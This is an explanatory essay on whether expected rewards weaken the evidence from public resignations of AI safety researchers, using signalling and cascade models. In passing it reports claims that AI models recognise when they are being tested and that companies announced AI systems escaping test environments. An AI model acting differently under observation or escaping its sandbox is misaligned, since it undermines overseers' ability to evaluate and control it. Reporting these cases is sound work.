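# Do rewards for leaving weaken the evidence of AI safety resignations?

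## Public resignations from AI companies and the people who respond to them

Since 2023, several researchers have resigned from the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and, as they left, have publicly warned about the technology or their employer. Most of these resignations were from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google. The best-known and most recent case is that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher. On 8 September 2026 he announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic because the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. In October he repeated the warning at a New York City Council hearing, where he said he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current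 path (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

Many people treat such a resignation as evidence because someone who gives up a well-paid job over a danger presumably believes the danger is real, and presumably knows something about the systems they helped to build. But people who leave in this way may also gain press attention, the respect of others who share their worries, or a new job or grant. Observers therefore disagree about how seriously outsiders should take them.

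### Kinds of departure

A public exit is a resignation in which the person leaving publicly criticizes or warns about the employer or the industry. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* called it "loud quitting" when several senior people left AI companies within a week in February 2026. A quiet exit is a departure without public criticism, whatever the private reason. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left quietly in May 2024, six months after the company's board had briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reports at the time described Sutskever as a driving force behind the removal. Yet *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he expressed confidence in his farewell post that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI systems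 generally smarter than humans). Observers inferred a good deal from the timing, but Sutskever made no public accusation that they could evaluate.

Some resignations are harder to classify as public. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Only later did he write on X that the companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people and that "we may not survive this". Whether his resignation counts as public depends on how closely the post is linked to his departure.

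A dismissal is the employer's decision, so it reveals little about what the employee was willing to give up. The two sides do not always agree on what happened. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted friendly farewells in February, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

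Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing that an organisation has hidden. Newspapers regularly call Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the label. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said that he had not revealed any company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

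If a whistleblower produces an internal document, outsiders can check it, and it remains genuine even if the whistleblower leaked it for selfish reasons. Coxon instead offered a judgement about the future. Outsiders who cannot test that judgement have to rely on whether he seems sincere and well informed, so his motives matter more than those of someone who brings documents. Many of AI researchers' worries are also judgements about the future. TIME reported on a call for whistleblower-style protections that would give researchers in the industry a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI without fear of reprisal.

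### The researchers who left

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) also quoted him as saying Google had "acted very responsibly". His warning concerned the technology and the industry as a whole.

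Two researchers left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and directly criticized the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022 and worked on its governance team, quit in April, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (Gizmodo, *Daniel Kokotajlo*). Jan Leike resigned in May. He and Sutskever had led the "Superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, according to extracts from his posts in a forum thread, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. That complaint is more specific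 than most complaints from people who have left, and someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years there and announced his departure in January 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler called the race toward AGI "a very risky gamble". Adler argued that no lab knew how to solve alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems working toward human goals, and that even a company that wanted to be careful would feel pushed to speed up by rivals that cut corners.

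In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, resigned with a two-page, footnoted letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril". He meant a set of connected crises that went beyond AI, and he described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a guest essay for the New York Times about advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that users had confided their medical fears and relationship struggles to the chatbot, and that an advertising business built on those conversations would give OpenAI reasons to influence users in ways nobody yet understands. Her essay was not about human extinction, so her resignation is not evidence for the same claim as Coxon's.

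Coxon did different work from most of these people. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, traded commodities, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for researchers new to AI. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which engineers feed it huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend once tried to talk him out of this work, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but he continued. Hindustan Times said he did not have a large role among AI safety advocates, and a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher".

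Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety than OpenAI. He then raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere but thought no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

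### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, nonprofits and donors who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, both inside and outside the companies. Its nonprofits publish research, forecast how AI may develop and argue for regulation. Kokotajlo started a forecasting nonprofit after he left OpenAI. Some of the donors behind these groups have links to effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that aims to do as much good as possible, partly through charitable giving. Many of its followers consider preventing harm from AI an important cause. The community also overlaps with the "rationalists", a network that formed online around an interest in careful reasoning.

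Coxon's life before his resignation illustrates how small this world is. At school he read *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher influential in effective altruism. In London he lived at Newspeak House, a residential college where young people met to discuss technology and politics. Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's testing of its models for threats to national security, attended rooftop parties there. Coxon had also represented Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of the six members of his team, including Benton, went on to work for AI companies.

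Outsiders may find it odd that so many members of this community work for the companies they worry about. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and formed Anthropic in 2021. Leike also stayed in the industry, announcing within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI that he was joining Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024). The usual justification for working at these companies, which Coxon described in his posts, is that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better if careful people get there first.

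After Coxon resigned, two senior researchers who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported both statements and a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

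People who leave and people who stay can therefore share a fear of catastrophe, but they may disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside a company or outside it. In a later conversation at Stanford University, covered by NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

Part of the AI safety community publicly criticises the AI companies and may promote, hire or fund people who leave them. These critics are the most likely source of rewards for a public exit, other than the press. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at nonprofits quickly spread his statements, and some defenders of rapid AI development concluded that his exit was part of a coordinated plot.

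### Equity, vesting cliffs and non-disparagement clauses

AI companies pay their researchers partly in equity, which means shares or similar rights whose value depends on how the company does. Employees earn this equity over time, and the portion they have earned, called "vested" equity, is normally theirs to keep even if they leave. Many companies also set a vesting cliff, a date before which an employee who leaves keeps none of their equity. Anthropic's cliff came after six months, according to Coxon, who left after four and so gave up all of his Anthropic equity. He kept the equity he had earned at OpenAI.

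People with vested equity in a private company may have to wait to sell it until the company permits a sale or lists its shares on a stock exchange. In the forum thread on Leike's resignation, the author argued that what matters for OpenAI staff, who held "PPUs" as a substitute for ordinary shares, is whether they are allowed to sell them. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, which made its shares unusually valuable to anyone who held them, or was about to, when Coxon left.

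Equity also affects how people interpret a warning. People often suspect that talk of world-ending machines works as advertising for AI companies, since it implies that their products are extremely powerful. An employee with shares would profit from it. Coxon anticipated this objection when he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

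In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper, as quoted by Futurism, thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said he had not known about. Critics in the forum thread objected to the threat itself, whether or not OpenAI had ever carried it out. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses.

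Such clauses make quiet exits hard to interpret. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing might have been content with the company or might have signed a promise to stay silent, and outsiders could not tell which. The clauses also made speaking out expensive, which is one reason observers took the people who spoke out so seriously. Attention, standing and offers of work from the critic network make a public exit less of a sacrifice and could even leave the person better off. It is unclear how much outsiders can still learn from a resignation when leaving brings such rewards.

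## How an expected reward changes what a resignation tells us

A public resignation can be evidence for three claims: that the person resigning believes their warning, that the company has behaved badly, and that the warning is true. A reward for leaving does not weaken the evidence for all three equally, and a resignation can be strong evidence for one claim but almost no evidence for another.

### Sincerity, misconduct and truth

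Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reported that Coxon said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. This seems to contradict his statement to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He seems to have meant that racing toward AI that can improve itself is irresponsible even if a company breaks none of its own rules. According to Reporter.gr, he considered compromises on safety inevitable while the companies compete with each other and with Chinese rivals, but that is a prediction about what Anthropic will do.

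His sacrifice is therefore much better evidence of his sincerity than of misconduct. He gave up his Anthropic shares, which is a good reason to think he believes what he says, but he says Anthropic had not cut corners so far. His statement is some evidence in the company's favour, because someone who only wanted attention would have had a better story if he had accused his employer of something. That evidence is weak, because he had worked there for four months, on pretraining, and may not have been in a position to see a safety team back down.

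Whether the warning is true depends on what Coxon knows as well as on whether he means it. Some of what he told Mills is about the present, such as his claim that AI models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. Outside researchers can check that by testing models themselves, whatever his motives. His fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, and sincere people often make bad forecasts.

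Agreement from people who stayed is useful because no reward for leaving can explain it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while remaining at Anthropic, and added that the company had no plan yet. But the two men had probably encountered many of the same arguments at work, so Hubinger's reply is not fully independent confirmation. His reply mainly makes it harder to argue that Coxon invented his concern to profit from it.

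### Why a sacrifice is informative at all

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is evidence of a belief or quality because people without that belief or quality would have to give up too much to do the same. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed the idea by asking how employers can tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them.

In Spence's main example, two groups of applicants look identical, but one produces work worth 1 to the employer and the other produces work worth 2. Anyone can buy education, which in this example teaches nothing useful. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, perhaps because the more productive applicants find studying easier. These costs include time and psychological strain as well as money.

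Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without it. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive applicants get the education, so employers can tell the two groups apart perfectly. The same happens at any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

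The example works because the signal is easier to send for people who have the hidden quality. If it were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. In a public resignation, the hidden quality is concern about the danger. Forfeited shares are worth the same amount of money to a worried researcher and a relaxed one, but the worried researcher finds it unpleasant to stay, as Coxon did. On balance, leaving was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a colleague who thought all was well, so Spence's condition plausibly holds.

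Spence also noted that if education paid too well relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. Suppose we add to his example a foundation that gives 0.6 to anyone who completes the 1.5 units. A less productive applicant who studies now ends up with 1.1, which is better than 1, so everyone studies and employers learn nothing from the qualification. Employers could respond by asking for more education, since any requirement between 1.6 and 3.2 units would separate the groups again despite the foundation's money. A signal can therefore survive a reward if people can make a larger sacrifice to offset it. The value of a resignation as evidence depends on the leaver's expected net loss, meaning what they expect to lose by a public exit minus what they expect to gain.

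### A threshold model of public exits

A simple model shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the net loss from leaving falls. Suppose each researcher has some level of concern about their lab and leaves publicly if that concern exceeds t, their net loss from leaving. If a researcher would lose 2 by leaving and expects a reward worth 1, t is 1.

Researchers differ in temperament and in what they see at work, so concern varies within any lab. We assume it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 at a sound lab or 1 at a lab with a serious problem. A negative value means that a researcher actively wants to stay. Researchers leave if their concern exceeds t, so the share who leave is 1 − Φ(t) at a sound lab and 1 − Φ(t − 1) at a lab with a serious problem, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

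At t = 2, about 2.3 percent of researchers at a sound lab leave publicly, compared with 15.9 percent at a lab with a serious problem. A public exit is therefore 7.0 times as likely if there is a problem, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An outsider who previously saw a 20 percent chance of a problem, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplies those odds by 7.0, which gives a probability of about 64 percent. The table repeats the calculation for lower values of t, which represent easier exits, and for a researcher who stays silent.

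| Net cost of leaving (t) | Exits at a sound lab | Exits at a lab with a problem | Likelihood ratio of an exit | Chance of a problem after an exit | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 64% | 0.86 | 18% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 | 44% | 0.59 | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 1.7 | 30% | 0.32 | 7% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured concern inside AI companies on such a scale or worked out how many units of concern a job offer is worth, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

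The net cost of leaving, t, sets the minimum concern a leaver must have. Someone who leaves at t = 2 has a concern of at least 2, which is rare at a sound lab, while leaving at t = 0 shows only that the person was not keen to stay. Rewards therefore weaken the evidence. In this example, a reward that halves the net cost from 2 to 1 cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. Even if the reward made leaving profitable, with t at −1, an exit would still raise the probability of a problem slightly, from 20 to about 22.5 percent, because the exit rate would be 84 percent at a sound lab and 98 percent at a lab with a problem.

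An employee's silence becomes more informative as people lose less by leaving. When they would lose a lot, nearly everyone stays, whether or not the lab has a problem, so one person's silence tells outsiders very little. When they would lose nothing, a researcher who stays has passed up an easy chance to object, which lowers the probability of a problem from 20 percent to 7. A sceptic who thinks people now lose little by leaving publicly should therefore find the silence of other employees quite reassuring, while someone who thinks they still lose a lot should not.

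Misjudging the size of the reward can also reverse what a series of departures tells us. Imagine a lab with 100 such researchers who decide independently. At t = 2, about 2 of them leave if the lab is sound and about 16 if it has a serious problem. At t = 1, about 16 leave if the lab is sound and 50 if it has a serious problem. Sixteen public exits would therefore point to a serious problem if researchers give up a lot by leaving (t = 2), but to a sound lab if the rewards are generous (t = 1).

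### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that researchers can tell a sound lab from a bad one reasonably well. The gap of 1 between the two averages represents this ability. If the gap were only 0.5, the likelihood ratio of an exit at t = 2 would fall from 7.0 to 2.9, about the same drop as a reward would cause by lowering the net cost from 2 to 1. If researchers' concern were unrelated to whether the lab is sound, the ratio would be 1 however much they gave up.

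The same calculation applies if we replace "a serious problem" with "the warning is true", but the gap is probably different. A researcher may be well placed to notice that a lab is skipping tests, but may not be much better than a well-informed outsider at predicting human extinction. For a forecast like Coxon's, doubts about the researcher's ability to predict may matter more than doubts about their motive.

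The model also treats every leaver as sincere. Suppose that 5 percent of researchers at any lab leave for unrelated reasons, such as boredom or a quarrel with a manager, and add a safety warning because it makes them look better. At t = 2 the exit rates become 7.2 and 20.1 percent, and the likelihood ratio drops from 7.0 to 2.8. At t = 1 it drops only from 3.2 to 2.6. A few opportunists weaken the evidence most where sincere exits are rare, because they then make up a large share of the people who leave. Once outsiders allow for them, the difference in evidential strength between an expensive exit and a moderately rewarded one is much smaller than in the table.

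Some employees cannot speak out however worried they are, perhaps because they need the salary or have signed a non-disparagement clause. If half of the researchers could not speak out, the likelihood ratio of silence at t = 0 would be 0.77 rather than 0.32, while the ratio for an exit would not change. Silence is therefore less reassuring to outsiders when fewer of the silent employees were free to leave and talk.

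Finally, researchers do not decide independently. Two independent exits at t = 1 would have a combined likelihood ratio of almost 10. If the second researcher left mainly because a friend had left first, the second exit would add much less evidence. This can happen without a plot or payment, because people in a small community talk to each other.

### How rewards cast doubt on good deeds

The threshold model assumes that everyone values the reward equally. In practice, some people care much more than others about money or attention, which makes their motives harder to infer. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models this difficulty. In the model, people do good deeds partly because they want to help, partly for the material reward, and partly to look good. Observers see only the deed, which reflects all three motives combined.

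In the simplest version, where everyone cares equally about their image and generosity is unrelated to greed, the weight observers can put on a deed as a sign of generosity is

1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²).

Here y is the size of the reward, σ_a measures how much people differ in their wish to help, and σ_y measures how much they differ in how they value the reward. A weight of 1 means the deed reveals the person's generosity completely. If σ_a and σ_y are equal, the weight is 1 with no reward, one half with a reward of 1, and one fifth with a reward of 2.

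If everyone valued the reward equally, σ_y would be zero and the weight would stay at 1, because observers could work out how much of the deed was due to the reward and subtract it. This works for deeds that vary in degree, such as the size of a donation, but less well for a resignation, which is a yes-or-no choice. Outsiders can see that someone resigned but not how far past the threshold for resigning they were, so even a reward that everyone values equally weakens the signal. A reward that people value very differently weakens it further.

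Press attention is probably a reward of this second sort. Some people enjoy television interviews and others dread them, and outsiders rarely know which is true of a particular leaver. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, publicity has a similar effect on good deeds when people differ in how much they care about their image. Greater visibility makes people want to act well, but it also makes observers suspect them of acting for show. In one version of the model, making an already very visible deed eight times as visible only doubles the average pull of reputation, because observers give the deed a quarter of the weight they did before.

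A leaver could try to remove doubt about their motives by refusing the reward. Bénabou and Tirole described an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30 percent did. When participants could give the money to a cancer charity, 53 percent agreed. The men's responses changed much less. On this evidence, a researcher who turned down a paid job with the critic network, or gave away a speaking fee, might recover some credibility.

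The theory also suggests that few people might do this, because refusing a reward in public can itself look like an attempt to impress. Bénabou and Tirole showed that in some circumstances nobody turns rewards down, even though everyone would notice a refusal. So if people who leave AI companies don't publicly refuse rewards, that doesn't show that they left for the rewards.

For yes-or-no choices, Bénabou and Tirole used a rule much like the one in the threshold model. A person acts if the wish to help, the reward and the gain in reputation together exceed the cost. The gain in reputation comes from both the honour of acting and the stigma of not acting, and it depends on how many others act. When only a few exceptional people act, most of the gain comes from honour, which shrinks as more people join them. When almost everyone acts, the stigma of not acting matters more. Public exits from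 AI companies are still rare, so if the theory applies, the admiration that leavers receive should shrink as more people follow them, which would partly limit the effect of the reward.

In an experiment they named "Click for Charity", economists tested whether rewards reduce the image value of a good deed. They asked 161 Princeton undergraduates to press two keys in turn for up to five minutes and made a donation for every completed pair. The donation per pair started at one cent and fell as the total rose. The economists randomly assigned each student to work for the American Red Cross or the National Rifle Association, to earn the same amount personally or nothing, and to work in private or in public. Students in the public condition had to tell the others which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised, and whether they had also earned money themselves.

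The table gives the average number of pairs pressed for a charity that the student thought other students approved of.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No personal payment | 548 | 822 |
| Personal payment | 740 | 702 |

Without payment, students worked much harder when others would hear about it. Payment raised effort in private and slightly lowered it in public, though the drop could easily be chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. The most natural explanation is that the students expected their peers to be less impressed by a good deed that also earned them money.

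The experimenters ruled out two other explanations. Publicity made no clear difference when students worked for an unpopular charity, so they did not simply want to show off their typing speed. A separate group with strong financial incentives averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students in the public condition had not reached a physical limit either.

A follow-up with 151 people on exercise bikes at a university gym had results in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence because the experimenters did not assign the payments at random.

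The experiment measured how givers behaved, and it shows that people act as if observers will discount a rewarded deed. It did not measure what observers concluded or whether their conclusions were right. The sums were also tiny, and the rewards were money, whereas a researcher who leaves an AI company mostly gains attention and opportunities. The experimenters said that rewards other than money might weaken the signal less.

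### Which rewards weaken the signal

An expected reward is a benefit the leaver could foresee when deciding, while a realised reward is one that arrived after the exit, whether or not it was foreseen. Only expected rewards can have influenced the decision, so only they lower the net cost. If a researcher thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a reward worth 1, the expected reward was 0.1 and t falls only from 2 to 1.9. The likelihood ratio of the exit then falls from 7.0 to 6.4, even if the researcher later receives the whole reward. Critics who point to the huge audience for Coxon's posts need to show that he could have expected something like it.

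Rewards that people actually receive after resigning still matter in two ways. Someone whose income or standing now depends on sounding the alarm has a reason to keep doing so, and outsiders should consider this when interpreting that person's later statements. Others who are thinking of resigning can also learn from these rewards what to expect. Spence described a similar cycle in which employers learn from each group of applicants and adjust the wages they offer, and the next group responds to the new wages. A researcher who quit in 2024 had few earlier cases to learn from, while one who quit in late 2026 had several. The same reward may therefore weaken the evidence from a recent resignation more than the evidence from an early one.

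Whether the reward depends on the warning being right also matters. Journalists can give attention to any sufficiently dramatic warning, and the leaver keeps that attention even if the warning later proves false. Such a reward offsets the losses from resigning equally for people with and without good reasons for concern, and it may encourage leavers to exaggerate. A reward that comes only if the warning proves right is worth much less to somebody who does not believe the warning.

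In the threshold model, suppose that leaving costs 2 and that a reward of 1 arrives only if the lab has a serious problem. Each researcher starts from the same 20 percent estimate as the outsider and adjusts it according to their own concern. A researcher with a concern of 0 estimates only a 13 percent chance of collecting the reward, so it gives them little reason to leave. The threshold for leaving falls to about 1.6 and the likelihood ratio of an exit to about 4.9. An unconditional reward of the same size would reduce the ratio to 3.2. The conditional reward still weakens the signal, because some people who are only moderately worried now leave, but an exit raises the probability of a problem to about 55 percent, compared with 44 percent under the unconditional reward.

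A conditional reward could even make a resignation stronger evidence if researchers knew things that their level of concern did not fully reflect. In the extreme case where they knew for certain whether they would collect the reward, t would be 2 at a sound lab and 1 at a lab with a problem, and the likelihood ratio would rise to 22. This is one reason schemes that pay informants often do so only after the authorities have confirmed the wrongdoing. This arrangement is rarely possible for warnings about the far-reaching effects of AI, because outsiders may never be able to establish whether a company was reckless, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction.

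The effect of a reward also depends on who can receive it. If newspapers will interview anyone who leaves an AI company with a warning, the net cost of leaving falls for every employee, but if the critic network promotes or hires only people it already knows and trusts, the net cost falls only for members of the AI safety community. In that second case, with t at 1 for members and 2 for other employees, the likelihood ratio is 3.2 for a member's exit and stays at 7.0 for an outsider's, so an outsider's resignation in protest is stronger evidence.

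Observers often cannot tell which researchers belong to the community. If half of a lab's researchers were members and observers could not identify them, an exit would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. This is much closer to the ratio for members than to the ratio for others, because members would account for most of the exits. Coxon, for example, had friends in the community but no large role in it, so people can reasonably disagree about which rewards were open to him.

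Membership can weaken the evidence from a resignation even when there is no reward, because many members worried about AI before they joined a company. If members' average concern is 1 unit higher at every lab, whether or not the lab is sound, a member's exit that means giving up 2 units is exactly as informative as an ordinary employee's exit that means giving up 1. But members have also spent longer thinking about how AI could go wrong and may be better at recognising a serious problem, which would make their exits more informative. A sceptic who dismisses leavers because of their connections has to show that the prior worry and the rewards outweigh the expertise.

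## Media attention and standing among AI safety advocates

Almost anyone who leaves a well-known AI company with a public warning can hope for press attention, even without friends in the AI safety community. Some may also gain standing among people who share their worries. Either could make resigning less of a sacrifice if the researcher could foresee it.

### The audiences for three resignations

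Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the views of three resignation posts on X. Leike's post had 6.1 million, Sharma's had about 1 million, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Reports give different totals for Coxon's post because it was still gaining views. The earliest count in the table comes from TIME, as cited by the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The later ones come from Mills, Forlini, and *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

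| Post | Views | Time since posting |
|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90 million | Less than 24 hours |
| | Over 115 million | About one day |
| | Over 150 million | About two days |
| | 169 million | About five days |

Sharma's and Coxon's posts are the easiest to compare because we have a view count for each after about two days. Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's. It also had about 25 times as many as Leike's, though Leike's total may include views from the two years after he posted.

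X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so these figures are not numbers of people. One person can account for several views, and many people scroll past without reading. Lichtenberg overlooked this when he wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X".

He also called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which is an exaggeration. Leike complained about the priorities of one company, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sharma's letter was about several crises, of which AI was only one. Some of the difference in audience may therefore be because their messages differed. Adler's warning about a "very risky gamble" was closer to Coxon's, but Lichtenberg did not include it.

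The comparison also covers only resignations that journalists noticed. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly after accusing it in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. His accusation was more specific than Coxon's. Others may have posted warnings that hardly anyone shared, so the typical audience for a public exit is probably smaller than the table suggests.

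### How much attention a leaver could expect

A researcher considering resigning at the start of September 2026 could have looked up Leike's and Sharma's posts, which averaged about 3.5 million views. If the researcher saw a 2 percent chance of reaching 150 million views and otherwise expected 3.5 million, the expected audience would be 0.02 × 150 + 0.98 × 3.5, or about 6.4 million views. That is less than a twentieth of what Coxon received in two days. The 2 percent is a guess, but even at 10 percent the expected audience would be about 18 million.

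The benefit to the leaver probably grows more slowly than the audience. A million views can turn an unknown researcher into someone journalists call for comment, but going from 99 million to 100 million changes much less. A small chance of an enormous audience therefore adds little to the expected reward. The coverage a leaver can count on is mostly moderate, such as a few newspaper articles and interviews.

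Coxon had good reason to expect media attention. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) reported that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted on X. Hitzig announced her resignation in the New York Times, so she knew beforehand that she would have a national audience. A sceptic can fairly count this coverage as an expected reward in both cases.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the scale of the reaction surprised him, and in November he told the news agency AFP that he was "very surprised by everything", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He would have reason to say this even if he had hoped for fame. But the earlier view counts support his account, and Gizmodo's staff were just as astonished, since he had not revealed anything new.

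He did have some reason to expect a larger audience than Sharma's. In an interview with Wired, he attributed the reaction to timing and mentioned recent cases of AI systems escaping from their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such cases over the summer, about a week apart (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who followed the news in early September knew that people were more nervous about AI than they had been in February.

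Lichtenberg added another explanation, that Americans had turned against the data centres that run AI systems. Polls and other tracking showed opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about rising electricity prices. Hinton gave his warning in May 2023, when most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, but Coxon's reached an audience that already distrusted the industry.

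These explanations are plausible, but journalists proposed them afterwards. Nobody had predicted that an unknown researcher's post would be the one to spread. Someone in Coxon's position could have expected to get more attention than Sharma, perhaps several times more, but hardly 150 times more.

### Why a large audience says little about the truth

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have described how a belief can spread through repetition, which they call an availability cascade. As Lichtenberg explained it, someone expresses a belief and others repeat it. The belief then seems more plausible to everyone who keeps encountering it, so more people repeat it, regardless of the evidence. The name refers to people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

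A cascade can start from a true claim as easily as from a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma or Hinton. Some causes of his success were also unrelated to his claims about human extinction. For example, a voter who is angry about electricity bills may be more willing to share a post attacking AI companies.

Lichtenberg also discussed a related idea, the information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own judgement because so many others seem to have reached a conclusion. A small example shows how little a crowd can add. Suppose people decide in turn whether to share a warning, and each can see what everyone before them did. At first they think the warning is as likely to be true as false. Each person also has a private hint, perhaps from using AI at work, that is right two-thirds of the time. They share the warning if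 it seems more likely true than false, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own hint.

If the first two people both share the warning, the third will share it even if their own hint is negative, because two positive hints outweigh a single negative one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so they all share the warning, and others can't infer anyone's hint from their decision. If the first two people make different choices, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

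With these numbers, a true warning eventually sets off a cascade of sharing 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. A warning that everybody shares therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as two independent positive hints. The ratio is the same whether a hundred people share the warning or a hundred million. If ten people had judged the warning independently and all had positive hints, the ratio would be 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024.

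Even a ratio of 4 is probably too high for a post on X. People share posts because the posts frighten them or because they want to argue, and viewing a post requires no judgement. A few specialists who had each examined the question separately would be better evidence than Coxon's entire audience.

Cascades also bear on whether the attention motivated Coxon. Lichtenberg wrote that they often begin with essentially arbitrary events, such as an early post happening to get noticed. If so, a researcher could not have planned on one. Some sceptics reply that organised promotion caused the cascade in Coxon's case. Checking this would require knowing who shared his post and when.

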